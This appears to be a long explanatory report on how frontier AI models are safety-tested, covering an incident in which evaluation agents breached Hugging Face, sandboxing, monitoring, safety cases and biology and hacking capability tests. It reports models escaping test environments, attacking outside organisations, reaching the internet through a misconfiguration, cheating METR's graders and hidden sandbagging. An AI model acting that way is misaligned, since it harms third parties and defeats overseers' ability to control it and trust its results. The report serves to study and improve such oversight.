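The outside investigation can't establish how much of OpenAI's explanation is right. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier events in training, the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues reported that the redactions removed nothing important except where noted. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent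 investigation* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and asked for the kind of access that official investigators have after an American air crash.

METR later called for independent root-cause investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

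### Similar failures elsewhere

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that it had misconfigured, some of which dated back to April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found 19 instances in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos tried attacks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments that summer. The problem therefore can't be attributed to one careless company or one unusually persistent model.

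OpenAI had another failure after tightening its defences. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden its research systems. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In September an internal research model found a misconfiguration, briefly gained limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with internet access barred, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Later that month METR and Redwood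 reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

### Running a dangerous test safely

Testers should assume that the isolation around a model has gaps and look for them. The agents in July had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a server that did. Since then, OpenAI has put frontier training inside virtual machines on clusters cut off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, get online or contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The exercise needs repeating because engineers constantly change these systems, and an unrelated change can open a gap.

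A model that cannot browse is harder to test on tasks that involve browsing, and OpenAI had allowed limited web and software access because some work needed it. If testers decide that a particular test needs the live internet, they give up their main barrier and have to be able to see what the model is doing and cut it off.

No sandbox will be enough indefinitely. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that it is hard to build a box that is secure against something much smarter than you. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now also rejects relying on sandboxing alone. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools and is extending automated monitoring of chains of thought and actions to training and evaluation, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before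 the July breach. That is plausible, but the estimate comes from a reconstruction made when the company already knew what to look for. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they are doing, so the logs need to be kept where the agents cannot alter them.

An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June the responders had the alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, but they let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, because pausing for a false alarm wastes only some computing time, while ignoring a real one can mean that an uninvolved organization loses its servers. OpenAI is also building tools to end a run automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

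Testers should also check that the tasks are possible, because impossible ones gave the July agents a reason to look for ways around the test. A score is of little use if the agent was trying to fool the scorer. Some impossible tasks will get through any check, because even experts cannot always tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Testers can limit the damage by capping how long an agent may keep trying and by letting it report that a task cannot be done. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks to test conduct, by planting chances to attack the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

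Anyone whose systems a test has touched needs to be told quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had reported a crime to the police before it learned that the attack came from another company's evaluation. OpenAI had not known this either, so it could not have warned Hugging Face earlier. Prompt notice therefore depends on records that link outside connections to particular test runs, and on someone whose job is to notify those affected. By late October, a wider review of its models' activity had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents.

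### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that Google DeepMind's framework requires before release. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

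A safety case mainly shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must stop training unless they can explain why it is safe to continue, whereas an ordinary test lets training go ahead unless someone finds a problem. For the July evaluation, OpenAI would have had to defend a claim such as "these agents cannot reach the internet". A reviewer could then have asked what the agents could reach, and the answer would have included the shared software server, which agents had already misused in May. The reviewer might not have asked, but someone would have had to write the assumption down.

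OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Nobody can yet calculate what a model will do when given an impossible task, the way an engineer can calculate the load on a wing, so a safety case has to rely on tests of earlier models and on containment. thezvi was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought that companies that fully implemented it would be far ahead of current practice.

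By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A safety case that the developer writes and approves itself is still useful because the developer has to state its reasons, but it does little to protect outsiders if the developer wants a particular answer.

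### A wait before new models help build their successors

Internal use is riskier when the work is AI research. If a company immediately uses a new model to improve the next one, flaws that its tests missed can affect the successor, and each generation may arrive faster than the last. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

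Even a two-week wait is now a substantial part of the time between model releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart, so a 14-day wait would take up about 29% of that interval and a 60-day wait would outlast it. The slowdown would be much smaller than 29%, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait and would lose only the new model's advantage over it. The more practical benefit may be having two weeks to test the model and watch it on safety work before it starts to influence its successor. Anthropic has already limited staff use of one frontier model for a similar reason, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

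Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic is keeping to the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, pointed out that the company itself decides what counts as capability research and what as exempt safety work, and that nobody has promised to check the wait or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. The boundary is blurred, since a better tool for finding errors in training code would help with both. The blog raised the same objection to Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next training run, because no outsider had seen the original date. It conceded that a prospectus filed in October had mentioned such a delay and that a false statement there would carry legal risk, but the 14-day wait has no similar support.

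The wait is still useful despite this objection, but it requires better records. A company can log which jobs call which model, and evaluators embedded at Anthropic could compare the log with the date training ended. They would still have to judge borderline jobs, but they could at least establish whether the company had waited.

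## Testing for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities in the areas where it has thresholds: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer trains to answer requests that the public version refuses, to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone with better prompts or more time might get it to do more.

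### Written tests in biology

The easiest biology tests to run are written questions. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that has worked with dangerous biological agents in national security, wrote long-form questions on each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and another model graded the answers. OpenAI found that a helpful-only GPT-5 seemed able to pull together relevant information on every stage. That alone is weak evidence of danger, because someone who has read how to do an experiment often still can't do it. OpenAI believes that a novice's main obstacles include a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down.

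OpenAI's other tests for the High level therefore cover laboratory know-how and experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied a virology test in which the model reads about a laboratory problem and picks out the true statements from a list of four to ten. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published procedures that the testers changed to include serious errors. A set of 60 multiple-choice questions covers know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up procedures they had used themselves, altered any that came from publications, and wrote 156 questions about realistic mistakes. Experts have taken all of these tests, and OpenAI treats a score matching a strong expert's on each as a sign that a model may have reached the High level.

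| Test | Expert mark | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 41.4% (SecureBio's run) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | below 42% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | between 63% and 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | one point above o3 | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology scores, including the virologists' own average of 22.1%, look low because the marking is strict. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so random guessing on a ten-statement question would succeed about one time in a thousand.

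Refusals make Astra's results hard to interpret. Astra scored 63.3% on the tacit-knowledge questions, or 38 right answers out of 60. OpenAI then counted its refusals and deliberately vague answers as correct, which added 16 and raised the score to 90%. The expert mark is 80%, so whether Astra beats it depends on how many of those 16 questions it could have answered. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the count, which here would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

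A helpful-only model avoids most of this guesswork, but its score may also be too low. When SecureBio gave GPT-5 a test on human pathogens, the ordinary model scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. Removing the refusals may have made the model less capable.

OpenAI concluded that Astra scored above the expert level on every test except ProtocolQA, and rated it High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench because models may now score too close to the maximum. These tests were most useful while models failed them, since a pass doesn't show whether a novice would make progress with the model's help.

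Testing for the Critical level is newer and less settled. OpenAI's Critical tests mostly require a model to predict experimental results, such as how well altered versions of a virus used as a gene carrier will assemble. The results are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests. On the gene-carrier test it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and the experiments are deliberately less dangerous than the work they stand in for. OpenAI also retired an older test of protein design, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the name of a software setting that each question had only one right answer.

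### The trial with 153 novices

Uplift is the improvement that a model makes to what people can do. The most direct way to measure it is to have people do laboratory work with and without a model. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

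The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. GPT-5 became available to this second group on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff gave them safety training and goals but no protocols, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

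The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these represent the central steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with a language model completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The smaller measures, however, tended to favor the model group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but dropping the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The model group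 was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, but these steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What a trial of this size could miss

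Very few people in either group finished the three tasks, so the researchers could detect only a large effect. The main result therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no useful help.

Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

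Here p₁ is the true success rate without a model and p₂ is the rate with one. The value of a depends on how strict the significance test is, and b depends on the desired power. For an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84. With 76 people in each group and a p₁ of 6.6%, p₂ is about 22%. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. That lowers a to 1.645 and p₂ to about 20%. They ended up using a slightly stricter one-sided test, so p₂ for their study is probably between about 20% and 22%.

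Access to a model would therefore have had to roughly triple the novices' success rate for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers themselves calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold improvement from these models, for these people, is hard to believe. A doubling is still quite possible. By the formula above, detecting a doubling with 80% power on a one-sided test would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

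The trial was underpowered because the researchers overestimated how many people would succeed. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the sequence, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, they forecast 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The trial established how rarely unaided novices succeed, which had been disputed, so anyone planning another can now choose a sensible size.

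### Why novices got so little from capable models

Models that beat virologists on written tests hardly helped novices complete the laboratory work, and at least part of the gap seems to come from how people use them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks to do entirely on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Yet the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

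The laboratory participants had the same trouble. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, errors that a novice is unlikely to spot. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show what is going wrong in an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle a pipette teaches things that text can't.

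Better training might have helped the volunteers get more out of the models, but those who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. The trial can't show how much of the gap would close with practice. This matters for risk because an attacker with a year to prepare would get more practice than the volunteers did.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), recommended running new trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker written tests that developers can repeat for each model. Four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, so waiting for a trial before every release would be impractical. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the $2.9 million that METR gives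 for one leading set of biology questions. The proposal also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a greater risk, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

Without a newer trial, OpenAI's evidence about what people can do with a model is much older than its evidence about Astra itself. Its rating of Astra is therefore less well supported than the test scores suggest, and OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

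### Routes to a weapon that the trial leaves out

The trial was easier than a real attack because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project. But it could also understate the danger because it left out experts. A trained biologist asks better questions than a novice and notices more wrong answers, so experts may be the first people a model helps to do something catastrophic. METR urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though these are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

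A person might also hand part of the work to the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, where earlier models could only explain how to use the tools. This lets more people use specialised software and lets experts test far more designs. A trial that measures how well a novice follows advice would not capture either effect.

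SecureBio has begun to measure this kind of work. In one test, an agent has to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. The helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio also tests whether models can help someone get around DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Astra's average score was almost the same as its predecessor's, but one of its answers was the first to get full marks from SecureBio. SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would work reliably in practice.

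### Hacking exercises

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can do the whole job on a computer. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break in and retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. The challenges ranged from high-school to professional level, and OpenAI counted one as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. This scoring is generous, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12, but it is reasonable here because an attacker can usually keep trying. GPT-5 did about as well as o3.

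A single break-in is only part of most attacks, so OpenAI also used a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must plan an operation and carry out several steps in sequence. GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios without hints. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller and supposedly weaker model, solved one of them twice in 30 trials. OpenAI attributed this to the smaller model working longer before it stopped. If that is right, the larger model's score partly reflected how soon it stopped, and testing only the larger model would have underestimated what the GPT-5 family could do.

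Pattern Labs, an outside security company, tested GPT-5 on its own hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and OpenAI rated the model below High for hacking.

Thirteen months later, these tests were of little use for Astra. OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag set because newer models solved nearly everything in it. Most of the replacement tests use flaws in real software, and OpenAI reports that Astra did far better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

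| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: attacking the kinds of software that confine AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: finding and using flaws in real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long operations, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

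Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, ran the last two. It also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. Cost deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an attack that works one time in twenty is a serious threat if the attempts are cheap.

OpenAI also reran ExploitGym, the test whose July run ended in the attack on Hugging Face. The updated version keeps the environment offline throughout and no longer lets agents install software, which closes the kind of route the July agents used. Astra still outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol.

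### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages' code. This is the most impressive result but also the least informative, because the flaws were public and Astra's training data may have included some of them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead broke in using a different past flaw from memory.

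OpenAI responded by building a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on the set it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra couldn't have remembered those two from its training data, so finding them is much better evidence of skill than the perfect score.

OpenAI's own specialists then gave Astra widely used, well-defended products to attack in a laboratory. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also went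 from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's findings are more mixed. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a lot of time and many helpers, or because the two teams mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a browser and an operating system are only two, though very widely used ones, so OpenAI interpreted the evidence fairly broadly. That is the safer way to err, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to choose a lower rating, since the one it gave delayed the release and added to its costs.

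None of these tests shows how an attack would go against an organisation whose security staff notice the intrusion and respond. Irregular does test evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Astra averaged 52% on evasion, compared with 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests that evasion is the weakest of these skills. GPT-5 averaged 51% on evasion a year earlier, but the challenges have changed since then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

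### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR spent three weeks testing whether GPT-5 could dangerously speed up AI research or act outside anyone's control, mainly by measuring the model's time horizon.

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks and has the model attempt each task repeatedly. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Task length here means the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. It may also fail at a task that would take a person half an hour.

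METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 was wide, from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, because the estimate depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. METR's figures for the later GPT-5.6 Sol are in dispute.

METR used the horizon to judge several ways in which GPT-5 might cause a catastrophe, as OpenAI summarises:

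- The model might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
- It might mislead researchers about its own abilities, or sabotage their work.
- It might replicate itself outside anyone's control, a danger known as rogue replication.

METR judged all of these unlikely, because each seemed to require a time horizon much longer than about two hours. That reasoning depended on the measurement being roughly right. METR identified at least seven tasks on which GPT-5 never succeeded and checked that the failures reflected real limits of the model rather than faults in the test. A monitoring model reviewed 789 of GPT-5's attempts and found no clear evidence that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. When METR asked, OpenAI assured it that nothing in GPT-5's training would make the results misleading.

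The argument is sound within its limits, but outsiders have to take some of it on trust because METR could not independently confirm all of OpenAI's assurances. METR also acknowledged that it had taken no rigorous measures against a model trying to deceive it. It thought GPT-5 was too weak to deceive it undetected and expected later models to need much stricter testing.

METR added a safety margin, writing that its conclusions would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement lengthened the time horizon by a factor of 1.5, so a second one would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. If horizons double every four months, models pass that point in about ten weeks. The margin was therefore useful for judging updates to GPT-5, but not the models of 2026.

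### Measuring how much AI research a model can do

Developers have their own tests of how well models can do AI research. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 improved modestly over earlier models but did not reach the High level. The hardest test was a set of 20 problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model. OpenAI later found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so a low score was weaker evidence of safety than it appeared in 2025.

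For Astra, OpenAI used tasks closer to its researchers' daily work. One test contains 41 real faults from the company's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. In another test, the model has to train a small language model as fast as possible on a single high-end processor. The score is the fraction by which the model cuts the original training time. The best human solution scores 72.4%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, though OpenAI points out that tuning a small training run is very different from designing and managing a frontier one.

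OpenAI concluded in September that Astra was below High for AI research, but by 17 November it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

Outsiders can check very little of this testing. The fault-finding test uses faults from OpenAI's private code, so nobody outside the company can rerun it without OpenAI's help. Another test uses the company's own hardware. Publishing either test would give away secrets and let future models train on the answers. In biology, however, SecureBio can run its own questions on a model and compare its results with the developer's.

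The tests also don't directly measure how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, which is what the company's High threshold concerns. They measure whether the model can finish a set task that has a known answer. Much of research is choosing which problem to work on and noticing when a result is wrong, and a test with an answer key leaves most of that out. The biology trial is a reason not to use test scores to infer how much a model helps people. Hong and colleagues point out that trials in software development, education and political persuasion have also often produced results that no one would have expected from benchmarks.

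A company could measure directly how much a new model helps with research by listing research tasks, choosing at random which ones its staff may use the model for, and comparing how long the two groups of tasks take. It would already have the staff, the tasks and the model. The main drawback would be some slower work for a few weeks. An outside evaluator could assign the tasks at random and check the timings without seeing the company's code.

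## What a test score does and does not show

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can result from a weak model or a weak test. The testers may have given the model too little time, counted its successes wrongly, or stopped before a rare event could occur. Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to question a high score than a low one, because a high score can delay a release.

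### Getting the most out of a model

Refusals are the easiest obstacle to recognise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the protections on a commercial model can hide the full extent of its ability. Reading the chain of thought helps testers tell a refusal from an inability. Either the ordinary or the helpful-only version may do better, as with GPT-5 in biology, so it is safer to test both and use the higher score.

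Tools and computing time are harder to judge. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a far larger computing budget than usual, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to take in, their software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary so the attempt could continue.

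On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by about 12 percentage points. The gain varied widely between models, and the researchers used only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, rose by a similar amount. Scores on two software tests rose by about one point or less, but their usual budgets were already large. Scores on a medical test also barely rose, even though its usual budget was small, so a larger budget doesn't always help.

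A larger token budget helps models a great deal in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular both raised the token limits on their own hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

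Tests with a small token budget miss the most worrying abilities first, because those abilities involve longer tasks, which need more tokens. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore recommends reporting how the success rate changes as the token budget grows. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

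More attempts also raise scores. OpenAI first ran ChatGPT agent 16 times on one simulated attack and saw no successes, then later ran 30 trials and saw one. If the true success rate is one in 30, 16 trials will all fail 58% of the time, so the first result was weak evidence that the agent could not carry out the attack.

A score also depends on the feedback a model gets between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 9 points when they got no feedback and 25 when they were told whether each answer was right. Testers should match the feedback to what someone would get when carrying out the threat being tested. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack works, whereas a novice with a dead cell culture may never learn why it died.

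The most demanding option is to train the model on the task itself. METR expected that it might need to do this as models approached dangerous levels, partly because a capable model could underperform on purpose. Researchers study deliberate underperformance by building models with hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares ways of recovering such abilities from a small model from Mistral. In one version, a password unlocked the ability. Showing this model five worked examples brought its accuracy to 58%, while retraining all its weights on the task averaged only 28%. In another version, the hiding method had disrupted the model's internal processing, and accuracy was 27% with examples and 58% with retraining. A tester who doesn't know why a model is underperforming therefore needs to try both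 methods.

Techniques for drawing out hidden capabilities also improve. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way of adjusting a model's internal activity that worked as well as retraining when tested on eleven password-locked models. An earlier comparison had found that this general approach failed. The eleven models were much smaller than frontier ones, but the result is a reason to retest old models with new methods and to be especially careful before publishing weights.

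### The GPT-5 setting that OpenAI did not fully test

There is a fairly good case for using gpt-5-thinking's safety results as a proxy for those of gpt-5-thinking-pro, which applies extra computing power in parallel. Both settings use the same trained model, so both should have the same learned refusals, and OpenAI's biology filters covered all traffic from both.

OpenAI also made an exception for biology, running those tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because GPT-5 was close to the High threshold there and parallel computation can raise some scores. Results from McFadyen and colleagues support that choice. Spreading computing power across separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests, which made up most of the biology tests, and least on tasks where the model works inside a computer system. For hacking, OpenAI's 12-attempt scoring was already at least as generous as letting a product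 choose among 12 attempts.

The case against applying the underlying model's score to the product is stronger for the general safety tests, which measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer. Suppose a model gives one 1% of the time, and a product generates eight answers and shows the user one of them. The chance that at least one of the eight is forbidden is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The product might show a forbidden answer more than 1% of the time if it favours the most detailed answer, or almost never if it favours the safest. We can't tell which will happen just from knowing that the product uses the same model.

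OpenAI's assumption was reasonable but easy to check. Running a few hundred of the same prompts through both settings would at least have ruled out a large difference.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even with good elicitation, testers have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had in any public model tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

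| How METR counts attempts that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three rules have problems. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model seem too weak. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is as high as 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

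The choice also changes how the model compares with its rivals. The lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That conclusion is plausible, but the trend is least useful when a model departs from it, and the other scores came from the developer.

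METR was right to publish all three results, because a reader who saw only the first could not have known how fragile it was. Testers can also close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of trials. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

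(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million such trials. Even that might not be enough for a popular product, because a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a week across a billion weekly conversations.

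The rule also applies to dangerous abilities. GPT-5 failed all 30 unaided trials of a simulated network attack, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that its confidence intervals could be too narrow for success rates near zero. It calculated them by repeatedly resampling the recorded attempts, and if every attempt failed, every resample contains only failures.

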